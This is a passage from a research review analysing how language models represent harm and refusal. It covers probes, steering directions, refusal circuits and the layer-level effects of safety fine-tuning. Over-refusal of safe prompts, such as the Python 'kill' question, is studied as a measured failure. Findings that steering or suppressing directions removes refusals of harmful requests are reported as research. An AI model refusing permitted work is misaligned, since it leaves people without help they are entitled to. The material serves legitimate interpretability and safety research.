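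Wang and colleagues conclude that such probes mainly detect superficial patterns. Their experiments establish this for the probes, but not for the models. If harm and a certain phrasing always occur together in a probe's training examples, the probe can succeed by using either one, and it may rely on the phrasing even when the hidden state also represents harm. A probe's false alarm on the Python question is therefore no evidence that the model misread it.

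Matching the wording of harmful and harmless prompts gives a fairer test. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, filled shared sentence templates with harmful and harmless actions of similar length. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. A probe trained only on surface features scored 0.54, while one trained on internal outputs of Falcon-Mamba-7B, which uses a recurrent mechanism instead of attention, scored 0.99. At least in this model, the internal outputs contained information about harm beyond the surface features the study controlled for.

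Matching the prompts more closely lowered probe accuracy in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 213 sets of four prompts, each set on a single topic. Each set pairs an unsafe request with a harmless near-copy, and an unanswerable question with an answerable near-copy. Probes distinguished the unsafe requests from their near-copies with 82% to 86% accuracy in six models: Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and a further fine-tuned version of each.

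Neither experiment settles whether mistaken and correct refusals differ in the early layers. Both compare harmful prompts with harmless ones, and Son and colleagues kept only sets in which the models answered the harmless near-copy. A direct test would need pairs in which the model refuses both prompts, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a person?". The harmless and harmful prompts should use the same verbs and templates. The nouns have to differ because they change the meaning, so the probe should be tested on nouns and templates that were not in its training data.

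A word-counting classifier, trained and tested on the same split, would then show how much could still be predicted from the wording alone. If the hidden-state probe's accuracy started near chance and rose in later layers, the increase would reflect something the model had computed. Another control, suggested by Maskey and colleagues' twelve tasks, would be to compare cases where the model refused a text in one task with cases where it answered the same text in another.

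Wording can distort directions too, because a difference in means picks up any consistent difference between two groups. Reblitz-Richardson reduced this problem in GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model, by building a harm direction from paired harmful and harmless requests. The direction clearly separated the two kinds of request, but its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only 0.16. So different vocabulary is unlikely to be the only reason harm and refusal look separate, though the two directions came from different token positions.

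### Many directions with nearly the same effect

A single direction can look universal if researchers study only one kind of refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for eleven categories of refusal. Some concern harm, such as hate speech and help with crimes, while others cover questions with missing information, tasks beyond the model's abilities, or questions that treat the model as a person.

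In Gemma-2-9B-IT, directions from different samples of the same category were nearly identical, with average cosine similarities above 0.95. Directions from different categories typically had similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were almost at right angles. The directions therefore differ between categories by much more than sampling error would explain.

Adding the directions had a far more uniform effect. At high strength, almost every one made Gemma-2-9B-IT refuse nearly all prompts, harmful or harmless. Results were similar in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and in Qwen-7B-Chat, though a few directions had weaker effects. The style of refusal varied by direction. When a prompt asked how to steal money from an old lady, one direction made Gemma reply that it was an AI and not a person, and another made it reply that it didn't understand.

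The similarity comes partly from the high strength, because any two vectors that make a model refuse everything will score the same. Joad and colleagues note that the directions remain distinguishable at moderate strengths. At a strength of 30 in Gemma, adding the direction for unqualified professional advice made the model refuse 98% of harmful prompts and 82% of harmless ones, while the direction for incomplete questions made it refuse 92% and 38%. Some of this difference is due to how strongly each direction affects the model at that setting, since adding the professional-advice direction at a lower strength also caused fewer mistaken refusals. Suppressing the directions one at a time had much less uniform effects than adding them, so natural refusals may depend on different directions even though adding any one of them can cause a refusal.

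To explain how different directions could have the same effect, Joad and colleagues turned to sparse autoencoders. For each category, they ranked features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones:

$$\Delta_k = P(f_k>0 \mid \text{refused}) - P(f_k>0 \mid \text{answered}).$$

They describe a core set of features that recurs across categories and many other features specific to one or a few, such as those for transcribing audio and giving stock tips. On this account, each refusal direction combines the shared core with its own specific features.

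Two directions can look quite different and still cause refusal through a component they share. Suppose each is the sum of the same core vector of length 1 and its own private vector of length 1, which is at right angles to the core and to the other private vector. The cosine between the two directions is 0.5, but adding either direction increases the core by the same amount. If the core causes the refusal and the private vectors only affect how the model phrases it, then adding either direction has the same effect on whether the model refuses.

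Steering with an average of ten top-ranked features reproduced most of the effect, while random features had a much weaker effect, which supports a causal role for the selected features. The evidence that they form a common core is weaker. Joad and colleagues report that, depending on the layer, 878 to 893 of the top 1,000 features appear on all eleven lists. Their own pairwise comparisons rule this out, because some pairs of lists share as few as 731 features, and every pair would have to share any feature that appears on all eleven.

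The pairwise overlaps still run from 731 to 977 out of 1,000, which suggests extensive sharing, though the length of the lists may inflate these figures. Only a small fraction of features is active at any one token, so lists this long may include many features that barely responded to either group. The interpretation of the core is also uncertain. GPT-4 labelled one shared feature as a response to missing input when given examples from all the datasets, but as a response to malware and doxxing requests when given only examples about crime.

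Son and colleagues found a similar mixture of shared and specific components using matched prompts. Their directions for refusing unsafe requests (safety refusals) and declining unanswerable questions (knowledge refusals) had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. Signals specific to each type became prominent in the upper layers. They describe this as a model first committing to a refusal and then specifying the reason. A probe trained on safety refusals was 80% to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals.

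### Do the two accounts conflict?

Maskey and colleagues describe mistaken refusals as geometrically different from correct ones, while Joad and colleagues find that different directions have nearly the same effect. These claims are compatible because different internal states can lead to the same refusal. The first claim is about where prompts lie when the model refuses them without intervention, and the second is mostly about what happens when researchers push a model towards refusal.

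The papers also use "over-refusal" differently. Joad and colleagues give that label to one of their eleven directions, but they compute it by comparing XSTest's unsafe prompts with its safe ones. That makes it a direction for harmful requests, which helps explain its cosine similarity of 0.72 with the direction for help with crimes. We therefore can't learn anything specific about mistaken refusals from its similar effect in steering.

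In a separate check, Joad and colleagues did compute a direction from harmless prompts that received refusals. Setting that result beside Maskey and colleagues' measurements gives a better comparison:

| Study | Model | Source of mistaken refusals | Cosine with correct-refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maskey and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Sentiment analysis and translation | 0.41 |
| Maskey and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Extended set of tasks | 0.67 |
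| Maskey and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | Extended set of tasks | 0.90 |
| Joad and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | Large pool of prompts | about 0.10 |
| Joad and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | 23 XSTest prompts | about 0.53 |

The answer depends heavily on the model and the prompts. The two Gemma-2 rows compare different prompts on the same model. Mistaken refusals from the large pool had almost nothing in common with correct refusals, but those from XSTest, which contains questions like the Python one, overlapped considerably with correct refusals. The XSTest direction was closer to correct refusals than to the other mistaken refusals, with which its cosine was only about 0.15. This is suggestive at most, because there were only 23 prompts and the XSTest direction's cosine with correct refusals was close to the 0.5 that equal spacing would give, but it fits Maskey and colleagues' view that mistaken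 refusals have no single direction of their own.

Maskey and colleagues regard correct refusals as sharing one general direction, while Joad and colleagues found several. This is the closest the papers come to disagreeing, and much of the difference comes from what each group counted as a refusal. Maskey and colleagues compared refusals of harmful content across tasks, while Joad and colleagues included replies to incomplete or impossible requests. Four of Joad and colleagues' categories came from SorryBench, a benchmark of content that models should decline. The cosines between those categories' directions were 0.73 to 0.92, so one direction could summarise that narrower group fairly well.

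To repair over-refusal, it is important to know whether naturally over-refused prompts activate the shared core. Joad and colleagues' feature lists don't show this, because they come from contrasts between prompts that call for a refusal and harmless prompts. If over-refused prompts do activate the core, all three hypotheses remain open, since a misreading, a low threshold or a trigger word could each have activated it. If they don't, the refusal must have come about by another route, and a correction aimed at the core would not prevent it.

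### Before and after the refusal signal

The refusal direction may be only a middle stage in refusal. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) describes three stages: the model detects harmful content, combines the evidence along the refusal direction, and expresses the refusal in its late layers. Zhong and Li's own experiments concern the last stage. For the first, they rely on earlier work by Daniel Lee, Eric Breck and Andy Arditi, who identified features that represent what a prompt is about and feed into the refusal direction.

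They computed a direction for a compliant persona in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using instructions that asked the models to be either more or less compliant. Steering towards this persona sharply reduced refusals of harmful prompts, although more than half of Llama's replies became incoherent. The cosine between the persona direction and the refusal direction was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, whereas exact opposites would have a cosine of −1.

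Strengthening the refusal signal in an early layer did not bring Llama's refusals back, but strengthening it in late layers partly did. Removing the persona component in late layers also restored them. The refusal rate recovered most, to 96.8% against an original 97.4%, when the researchers removed the component at the same layer where they had added it, but this mostly undid their own change. Removing it two layers later is a better test, and it restored refusals to 85.9%, while removing a random direction there left the rate at 1.6%. Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes the refusal signal, but the persona controls whether the signal reaches the reply.

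Mistaken refusals could therefore arise before or after the model produces a signal along the refusal direction. Features for violence might respond to "kill" in the Python question and make the signal too strong. Alternatively, a cautious persona might turn a weak signal into a refusal when a more relaxed persona would not. Zhong and Li measured safety only on harmful prompts, so the second possibility is untested. It might explain why Llama 2 refused more of XSTest's safe questions with its original system prompt than without it. If the system prompt acts only in the late layers, each question's position along the harmfulness direction should be the same with and without it.

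## How much of the recognition of harm exists before refusal training?

Most of the evidence so far comes from models that had already learned to refuse, so it cannot show what refusal training added. Evidence from base models can, because they have not had that training. If a base model already represents a request for a bomb recipe differently from a request for a cake recipe, refusal training did not have to create that distinction and may only have had to connect it to refusing.

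### Harmful requests stand apart in base models

Arditi and colleagues checked whether the refusal direction exists before fine-tuning. They took the direction from a chat model, ran 128 harmful and harmless instructions through both the chat model and its base model, and measured the cosine similarity between each hidden state and the direction. In all four pairs of models, the base model's similarity was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones, much as in the chat model. They concluded that fine-tuning repurposes an existing representation for refusal instead of developing a new one.

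The researchers measured the base models' separation of harmful and harmless instructions only at a newline they added to each instruction, before the template tokens that lead into the reply. Zhao and colleagues later found that at the last token of the instruction, just before that position, hidden states group by harmfulness rather than by whether the model will refuse. The separation is therefore better evidence that base models recognise harm than that they are inclined to refuse.

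Results from simple classifiers also seem to suggest that models recognize harm before refusal training. In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on each layer's hidden states to tell malicious prompts from normal ones. Accuracy was near chance on the initial embeddings, approached 80% after the first layer and passed 95% a few layers later. They argue that models learn ethical concepts in pretraining. But vocabulary could produce the same rise in accuracy, because an embedding contains only its own token, while one layer of attention is enough to bring in telltale words from the rest of the prompt. Wang and colleagues showed that such classifiers can do very well on phrasing alone. Arditi and colleagues' comparison has a milder form of this problem because their harmful and harmless instructions came from different datasets.

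OLMo-3-7B allows a closer look because its developer, the research institute Ai2, released checkpoints from during pretraining as well as after it. Reblitz-Richardson computed directions that separate moral from neutral text in three datasets and followed them through 25 checkpoints. Their cosine similarity with their final pretrained form was 0.869 after 1,000 training steps and 0.999 by the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example replies, then turned them by about 40 degrees, to a cosine similarity of 0.757. Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning barely changed them further.

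Unrelated directions in a space this large have a cosine close to zero, so a cosine of 0.757 means that the representation is the same but rotated. If fine-tuning rotates every prompt's hidden state together, the prompts' positions relative to each other stay the same, and so does the model's reading of each prompt. Reblitz-Richardson describes the change as this kind of rigid rotation, but measured the directions, not the positions of individual prompts. The datasets also contain stories and ethical scenarios, not requests to a chatbot. A probe for moral content was 100% accurate at every checkpoint, including the earliest, which suggests that it could solve the task from vocabulary.

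### Base models sometimes refuse

In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that base models often refuse harmful requests, contrary to what Arditi and colleagues had assumed. They gave 100 harmful instructions from the JailbreakBench test set to base versions of Qwen1.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-9B and LLaMA-1-7B, and counted replies that opened with phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, while their chat versions refused 90% and 3%.

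The researchers laid out each instruction as a conversation between a user and an assistant, and this format probably explains many of the refusals. A base model continues text, and a refusal is a plausible next line when someone in a transcript asks an assistant for help with a crime. The model still has to recognize which requests an assistant would decline, but it is predicting what a character would say, and a different character might say something else. Kissane and colleagues warn that small edits to the prompt can change a base model's replies considerably, so the exact 48% means little, and the gap between 48% and 3% is more informative.

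The harmless requests were ordinary ones, which chat models rarely refuse, so the two identical figures of 3% are weak evidence that chat training added no over-refusal.

Kissane and colleagues also computed a refusal direction from 32 pairs of instructions in each chat model and added it to the corresponding base model, which then refused over 88% of harmful requests. Adding the direction could also make the base models refuse harmless requests. Directions computed from the base models had similar effects. In Qwen and Gemma, suppressing the direction almost eliminated the base model's refusals. The researchers concluded that chat training had strengthened a mechanism already in use in these two models.

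### Did base models learn to refuse from chatbots?

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and its replies soon spread across the web. Qwen1.5 and Gemma 2 came later, so their pretraining data may contain many examples of a chatbot declining a request. Learning to predict those examples is a form of refusal training, because it lowers the same loss as fine-tuning on written refusals, though refusals make up a much smaller share of the data. If the base models learned to refuse this way, Kissane and colleagues compared models that had a little refusal training with models that had a lot, and we should expect continuity between them.

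Developers can also deliberately blur the line between pretraining and instruction training. Alibaba mixed instruction data into the pretraining of Qwen2 and, by its own account, of earlier Qwen models. Kissane and colleagues were surprised that the Qwen1.5 base model handled the chat template well, since that format is rare on ordinary web pages. Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data, which may have left fewer examples of people answering harmful requests.

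The researchers included LLaMA-1-7B as a check because its web data was collected before ChatGPT's release. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, while Vicuna, a chat model made from it, gave long moral explanations. Steering with the base model's own direction often produced what the researchers call "incompetent refusals", in which the model says that it doesn't understand or can't help. Suppressing a single direction stopped Vicuna's refusals but not the base model's. So chat training seems to have added something new to LLaMA 1. One possible reason is the lack of chatbot text in its pretraining data, but LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model that sometimes just repeats the instruction, and the researchers leave the cause open.

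One reader suspected that developers had already given the newer "base" models some safety training and suggested testing Pythia, whose pretraining data is public. Kissane and colleagues replied that Pythia-12B refused 13% of harmful requests. With Vicuna's system prompt, which describes a helpful and polite assistant, the model refused all of them, though often "incompetently". They also note that Qi and colleagues (2024) had already found refusals in the base version of Llama-2-7B, whose pretraining data ends in September 2022.

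So leaked chatbot text cannot be the only source of refusals in base models. It could still explain why newer base models' refusals sound so much like a chat model's, and why directions transfer so easily in Qwen and Gemma. The older models are also weaker evidence for recognition of harm than their refusal rates suggest, because "I don't know how to do that" is a natural reply to any difficult request, and a model can give it without recognizing that the request is harmful. Pythia's 100% refusal rate would be much easier to interpret alongside its refusal rate on harmless requests under the same system prompt.

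Recent training data does not guarantee refusals either. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) tested OLMo-2-1B, a 2025 model, on 60 plainly harmful prompts. The base checkpoint refused few of them. After supervised fine-tuning, and at every later stage, the model refused nearly all of them.

The contamination objection is weaker against the evidence for recognition. News reports, novels and legal documents distinguished crimes from ordinary activities long before chatbots existed, so a base model could learn that distinction without seeing an assistant refuse.

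### The direction for refusal changes more than the direction for truth

Truthfulness offers a comparison for judging how much change is unusual. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) computed directions for truthfulness and refusal before and after training. For truthfulness, they took the difference in means between true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and the same sentence with "China" instead. These directions were very similar in the base, supervised fine-tuned and Instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier built from the base model's direction was 81% to 99% accurate on the Instruct model's hidden states across six datasets, always within four percentage points of one built from the Instruct model itself. Adding the base direction also flipped the trained models' true-or-false answers about as well as adding their own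 directions did. Mistral-7B gave similar results.

The refusal direction behaved differently. In Llama-3.1-8B, the base model's version had a very low cosine similarity with those of the trained models. Du and colleagues then added directions to trained models and counted how many harmless requests they refused:

| Model being steered | No steering | Its own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
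| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat | 3% | 68% | 27% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning only | 1% | 100% | 85% |

In the first three models, the base direction worked far less well than the model's own, but the last row is an exception. Du and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning leaves a model quick to refuse and that the later preference optimisation in the Instruct model reduced this tendency. If so, a model could answer nearly every harmless request and still be so close to its refusal threshold that a small push would make it refuse. However, the fine-tuned Llama model comes from Tülu 3, a separate project that started from the same base model, rather than from an earlier stage of the Instruct model's training. Differences in training data could therefore also explain the gap.

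Some of the apparent change in Llama may come from where the researchers measured. In each model, they chose the layer and token that gave the most effective direction. The token was the last in the prompt for the Instruct model and the fourth from last for the base model. The base model's template ended with little more than the word "Assistant", so that token was probably at or near the end of the instruction, where harm is more prominent than refusal. The comparison may therefore partly repeat Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmfulness and refusal have different directions.

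In Gemma and Qwen, however, the base and chat directions came from the same layer and the same position from the end, and the base direction still induced few refusals. Du and colleagues also suppressed the base direction, which removed most refusals of harmful requests in the Qwen chat model but few in the Gemma and Llama chat models. Qwen therefore shows more continuity between its base and chat models than their general conclusion about limited transfer suggests. This agrees with what Kissane and colleagues found in the same model.

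### Why directions transfer one way

Kissane and colleagues moved refusal directions from chat models to base models with success. Du and colleagues had little success in the opposite direction, although both groups studied Gemma-2-9B and Qwen1.5-0.5B. A small example shows how both results can hold. Let *m* be a direction for harmful subject matter and *u* a direction that later layers turn into a refusal, with both of length 1 and at right angles. Suppose the differences in means are

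$$r_{\text{base}} = 5m + 0.5u, \qquad r_{\text{chat}} = 0.5m + 5u,$$

and that either model refuses when it receives at least 3 extra units of *u*. Adding the chat direction supplies 5 units, so both models refuse. Adding the base direction supplies only 0.5, so the chat model goes on answering. The cosine between the two directions is about 0.2.

In this example, the later layers could already turn *u* into a refusal before chat training. Training changed how strongly harmful prompts activate *u*. That would change the decision about whether to refuse while leaving the recognition of harm unchanged.

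Adding base Llama-3.1-8B's own direction made it refuse 59% of harmless requests, which could not happen in the example. Part of what that direction contains must therefore already cause refusals in the base model, and training may have weakened this mechanism while building a stronger one. Kissane and colleagues adjusted the strength of the vectors they added, whereas Du and colleagues added them at their original length, so a longer base vector might have worked better. However, length cannot explain the low cosine similarity in Llama.

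Reblitz-Richardson found a similarly low cosine similarity of 0.155 between the base and final refusal directions in OLMo-3-7B. For 95% of comparable random directions, the similarity was below 0.070, so the base model had a weak precursor. This precursor did not become the final refusal direction during pretraining. It stabilized over 13 late checkpoints, while its similarity to the final refusal direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155. Noise is unlikely to explain the low similarity, because directions computed from separate halves of the prompts agreed almost perfectly.

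At first sight, this contradicts Arditi and colleagues, who found that the chat model's direction separated harmful from harmless prompts in base models. But the distance between the two groups' averages along the chat direction is

$$(\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}})\cdot \hat r_{\text{chat}} = \lVert r_{\text{base}}\rVert \cos(r_{\text{base}}, r_{\text{chat}}),$$

where both averages come from the base model and $\hat r_{\text{chat}}$ is the chat direction scaled to length 1. If the base difference has length 10 and the cosine is 0.155, the averages are 1.55 apart. Were the hidden states in each group to vary by only about 0.3 along that direction, the groups would hardly overlap. A direction can therefore sort a base model's prompts well while accounting for only a small part of how they differ.

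This does not fully resolve the disagreement, since Arditi and colleagues found that base and chat models expressed the direction to a similar degree. The two studies used different models and different tokens. Arditi and colleagues measured just after the instruction, while Reblitz-Richardson took the refusal direction from the template token before the reply. Recognition of harm could carry over from pretraining at the earlier position, while fine-tuning builds something mostly new at the later one. That would fit Zhao and colleagues' account, but nobody has compared both positions in the same base and chat models.

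In OLMo-2-1B, Labunets found no working refusal direction at the base checkpoint, but the direction found after supervised fine-tuning was closely aligned with the final one. The base result is hard to interpret because the base model rarely refuses, which leaves few refusals for any intervention to remove. The result therefore cannot rule out a weak precursor like the one in OLMo-3.

### Circuits that can refuse on their own

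In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for refusal in individual neurons instead of directions. They searched each model for a *refusal circuit*, a small set of MLP neurons that could produce refusals with the other MLP neurons switched off. They kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted only which neurons to include.

When intact, Llama-3-8B refused 48% of harmful queries, Qwen2.5-7B 35% and Mistral-7B about 16%. In each model, a circuit with less than 1% of the neurons refused every harmful query in the test. Removing the circuit almost eliminated refusals, though removing the same number of random neurons from Qwen also eliminated more than half of them. Yu and colleagues present all three as base models, but their appendix identifies the Mistral model as the instruction-tuned version, so only the Llama and Qwen results are evidence about what exists after pretraining alone.

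The 100% refusal rate is limited evidence that base models contain a complete safety mechanism, because the researchers tested the isolated circuits only on harmful prompts. A circuit that refused every prompt, including harmless ones, would have scored just as well. The search could also have created some of the ability it found, since choosing neurons to match example refusals is a kind of training. The circuits are good evidence that pretrained weights contain parts from which a refusal can be assembled, but they provide little evidence about whether those parts recognise harm.

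Yu and colleagues next fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on refusals and extracted a new circuit at each of a series of checkpoints. They compared circuits by *Jaccard similarity*, the number of neurons two circuits share divided by the number in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

The similarity between circuits at successive checkpoints fell from 98% early in training to 78% after 20 checkpoints. For circuits of equal size, 78% means that about 88% of the neurons in one are also in the other. Later circuits were around 60% similar to the base model's. The researchers interpret this as gradual drift and suggest that it may explain why safety training can damage other abilities.

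Their other result makes it hard to attribute the drift to training. Independent searches on a single checkpoint found circuits with an average similarity of only 26%, so the same model contains many different circuits that can produce refusals. This similarity is still far above chance, which would be below 1% for random sets of this size. But it is lower than the similarity between the base circuit and circuits from later in training. The tracked circuits were more alike because each search started from the circuit found at the previous checkpoint. Some of the fall from 98% to 78% could therefore come from the search moving between equally good circuits. Repeating the tracked search on a model with fixed weights would show how much.

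### Ambiguous prompts before and after training

Much of this evidence makes sense if pretraining teaches a model to tell plainly harmful requests from plainly harmless ones and gives it some ability to write a refusal, while refusal training greatly strengthens the connection between recognizing harm and refusing. The strength of that connection before refusal training seems to vary, with a good deal in Qwen1.5-0.5B and very little in OLMo-3-7B. This evidence doesn't show how the models read "How do I kill a Python process?", because nearly all the tests compared obvious crimes with everyday tasks. A base model could separate those two groups perfectly and still place the Python question halfway between them.

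Measuring that placement before and after training takes some care, because fine-tuning can rotate and stretch the whole representation. One solution is to give each model its own scale. For a prompt *x*, measured at the last token of the instruction, its relative position is

$$p(x) = \frac{\big(h(x)-\mu_{\text{harmless}}\big)\cdot r}{\lVert r\rVert^2}, \qquad r = \mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}.$$

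In both models, an average harmless prompt scores 0 and an average harmful one scores 1, whatever the angle of *r*. If the Python question scored 0.5 in the base model and stayed there after training, the model would have inherited its reading from pretraining. A rise from 0.1 to 0.5 would mean that training had changed the reading. Lu and colleagues found a stable coupling between harmful and ambiguous prompts, which is indirect evidence that the reading is inherited.

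Some behavioural evidence comes from Yu and colleagues, who found that before fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B refused 0.8% of the ambiguous but safe prompts in XSTest and Qwen2.5-7B refused 5.2%. By the same scoring method, these base models refused 55% and 61% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, another test set. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on refusals raised the XSTest figures to 18.8% and 28.4%, so most of the over-refusal in these two models appeared during fine-tuning. The researchers' own method, which trains only the neurons in a refusal circuit, was meant to limit this increase.

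The low starting rates do not prove that the base models read the safe prompts correctly. A base model might represent the Python question as fairly harmful and answer it anyway, because it has only a weak tendency to refuse prompts it represents as harmful. Base Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to 64.5% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, so it often didn't refuse questions of this style even when it should have.

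## Does refusal training alter the early layers or the late ones?

Yu and colleagues' fine-tuning made Llama-3-8B refuse far more of XSTest's safe prompts. Finding which layers changed would help separate the three hypotheses. Models seem to detect harm mostly before they write a refusal, so a change confined to the last layers would suggest that training altered the decision to refuse. A change in the first layers would be harder to interpret, because it could alter how the model reads the whole prompt or could be a shortcut that responds to a word such as "kill".

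Researchers can look for the change in the weights or in the hidden states, and the two need not agree. Each layer adds an update to the hidden state it receives, so for the same prompt before and after training,

$$\Delta h^{(L)} = \Delta h^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell<L} \Delta u^{(\ell)},$$

where $u^{(\ell)}$ is everything layer ℓ adds and Δ is the difference that training made. If training changed the weights of layer 8 alone, every later layer would still receive an altered input, and the hidden states would differ all the way to the output. A large difference in a late layer therefore doesn't show that training changed that layer.

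### Results from 2024

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, trained a small transformer on an artificial language in which every input pairs a task with the thing it acts on. They wanted harm to depend on the combination, as it does in English, where designing a bomb is unsafe but designing a bicycle or recounting the history of bombs is not. They then fine-tuned the model to answer unsafe inputs with a single "null" token, and ran similar comparisons on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and their chat versions.

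For each input they subtracted its distance to the average safe activation from its distance to the average unsafe one. Safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters after training, most clearly in the deeper layers, and stronger training methods pushed the clusters further apart. To find the cause, the researchers examined an MLP weight matrix *W* in each of the last two layers. If training adds ΔW to it, an input *a* produces

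$$(W + \Delta W)\,a = Wa + \Delta W a.$$

The second term was close to zero for safe inputs and much larger for unsafe ones, and it was mostly at right angles to anything *W* could produce by itself. A small change in the weights therefore moved unsafe inputs out of the space they had occupied but barely moved safe ones.

This looks like a change in the late layers, but Jain and colleagues chose the last two layers because the clusters were clearest there, so we can't conclude from the weight analysis that earlier weights stayed the same. Distances also tend to grow with depth because hidden states get longer, which is why Nguyen and colleagues divide each layer's difference by the average length of its hidden states. The result "close to zero for safe inputs" describes safe inputs in general, so a few ambiguous ones could have moved a long way without affecting it much.

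Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared models token by token rather than layer by layer. They measured how the next-token probabilities of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B differed from those of their chat versions on harmful questions with harmful answers. The differences were much larger over the first few tokens of the answer than over later ones. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers made its reply start with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the base version of Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%.

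Those figures suggest that refusal training can produce most of its effect by making an apology the most likely opening. But they measure differences by position in the reply, so they don't show which layers changed. The first token of a reply comes from a hidden state that has already passed through every layer, so a change at any depth could have made "I" and "apologize" more likely at the start.

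A third study from that year, *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, did compare layers. It converted intermediate hidden states directly into words, as if the model had stopped at that layer. Between about layers 16 and 24 of Llama-2-7B's 32, the chat model's hidden states produced words with a positive tone for normal prompts and a negative tone for malicious ones. The base model's hidden states produced much the same words for both, such as "answer". The researchers concluded that training links an existing recognition of harm to a refusal in the middle layers. However, the method would have missed a change in the first few layers, because their hidden states produce meaningless words.

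### The case for early change

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It found that safety training makes most of its changes in shallow layers, unlike any other training in the study. Chopra fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B IT, a 26-layer model. One copy learned to refuse harmful requests from WildJailbreak. The other three learned, respectively, to judge whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), to solve school mathematics problems (GSM8K), and to call software tools. Chopra trained each copy on 2,000 examples, except the tool-calling one, which was trained on 50.

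Chopra then compared hidden states before and after safety training, on held-out examples of the same task. Their directions were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.998 at layer 7, 0.996 at layer 13 and 0.980 at layer 22. Feature activations from sparse autoencoders trained on the original model changed much more, with a similarity of 0.898, 0.883 and 0.707 at the same layers.

The raw figures sound more stable than they are. If two hidden states have the same length, the size of the change relative to that length is

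$$\frac{\lVert \Delta h\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert} = \sqrt{2 - 2\cos(h_{\text{before}}, h_{\text{after}})},$$

which gives about 6% at layer 7 and 20% at layer 22. A shift of 20% could matter a great deal if it fell along a direction that later layers use to start a refusal. The SAE figures may in turn exaggerate the change, because an SAE fitted to the original model may describe the fine-tuned one less well.

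The claim about shallow layers rests on a further step. Chopra found the main directions along which training had moved the hidden states, pushed the original hidden states a typical distance along each one, and counted the features that switched on or off. For every direction that flipped unusually many features, Chopra listed the ten features it flipped most often. The table sets those counts beside the SAE similarities:

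| Training task | SAE similarity, layer 7 | SAE similarity, layer 22 | Flipped features listed, layer 7 | Flipped features listed, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.898 | 0.707 | 30 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 0.894 | 0.708 | 10 | 20 |
| Sentence inference | 0.874 | 0.557 | 10 | 10 |
| Tool calling | 0.949 | 0.873 | 10 | 50 |

Safety training is the only row with more flipped features at layer 7 (30) than at layer 22 (10). But the procedure lists ten features for each unusual direction, so these counts represent only three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

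Even the three directions may result from the procedure. Chopra kept only enough directions to explain 90% of the change. After safety training, the largest direction at layer 7 explained 89.3% by itself, so two more might have been enough to reach 90%. A direction counted as unusual if its flips were more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, but with only three directions, none can be more than about 1.41 standard deviations above it. When no direction qualified, Chopra took the top five, which here would mean all three. Three directions could pass the threshold only if at least ten were compared.

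The flipped features are also mostly unrelated to safety. GPT-5.4-mini sorted them by topic and classified only two of the 30 at layer 7 as safety-related. The rest concerned reasoning words, text structure, conversational style, code, foreign languages and unrelated trivia.

By SAE similarity, safety training changed layer 22 much more than layer 7, and the figures for safety training are almost the same as those for mathematics. Similarity can disagree with the flip count because a feature flips only when it crosses its threshold, while similarity depends on how strong the features are. For example, if one feature at layer 7 has strength 10 and three others have strength 0.5, silencing the three weak ones makes three flips but leaves the similarity at 0.996. If two features at layer 22 have strengths 10 and 2, swapping those strengths makes no flips but lowers the similarity to 0.38. The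 flip test also uses artificial pushes along one direction at a time, whereas similarity compares the hidden states that training actually produced.

Two features of the design would limit the result even with better counts. Gemma 3 1B IT had already gone through refusal training before Chopra started, so the experiment measures the effect of further refusal training, and much of that effect could be a change in how the model words its refusals. The safety examples used in training and testing were also all harmful requests, so nothing in the data discouraged the model from refusing everything, and no measurement could show whether the model had changed how it processes harmless prompts.

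### Features that appear only after chat training

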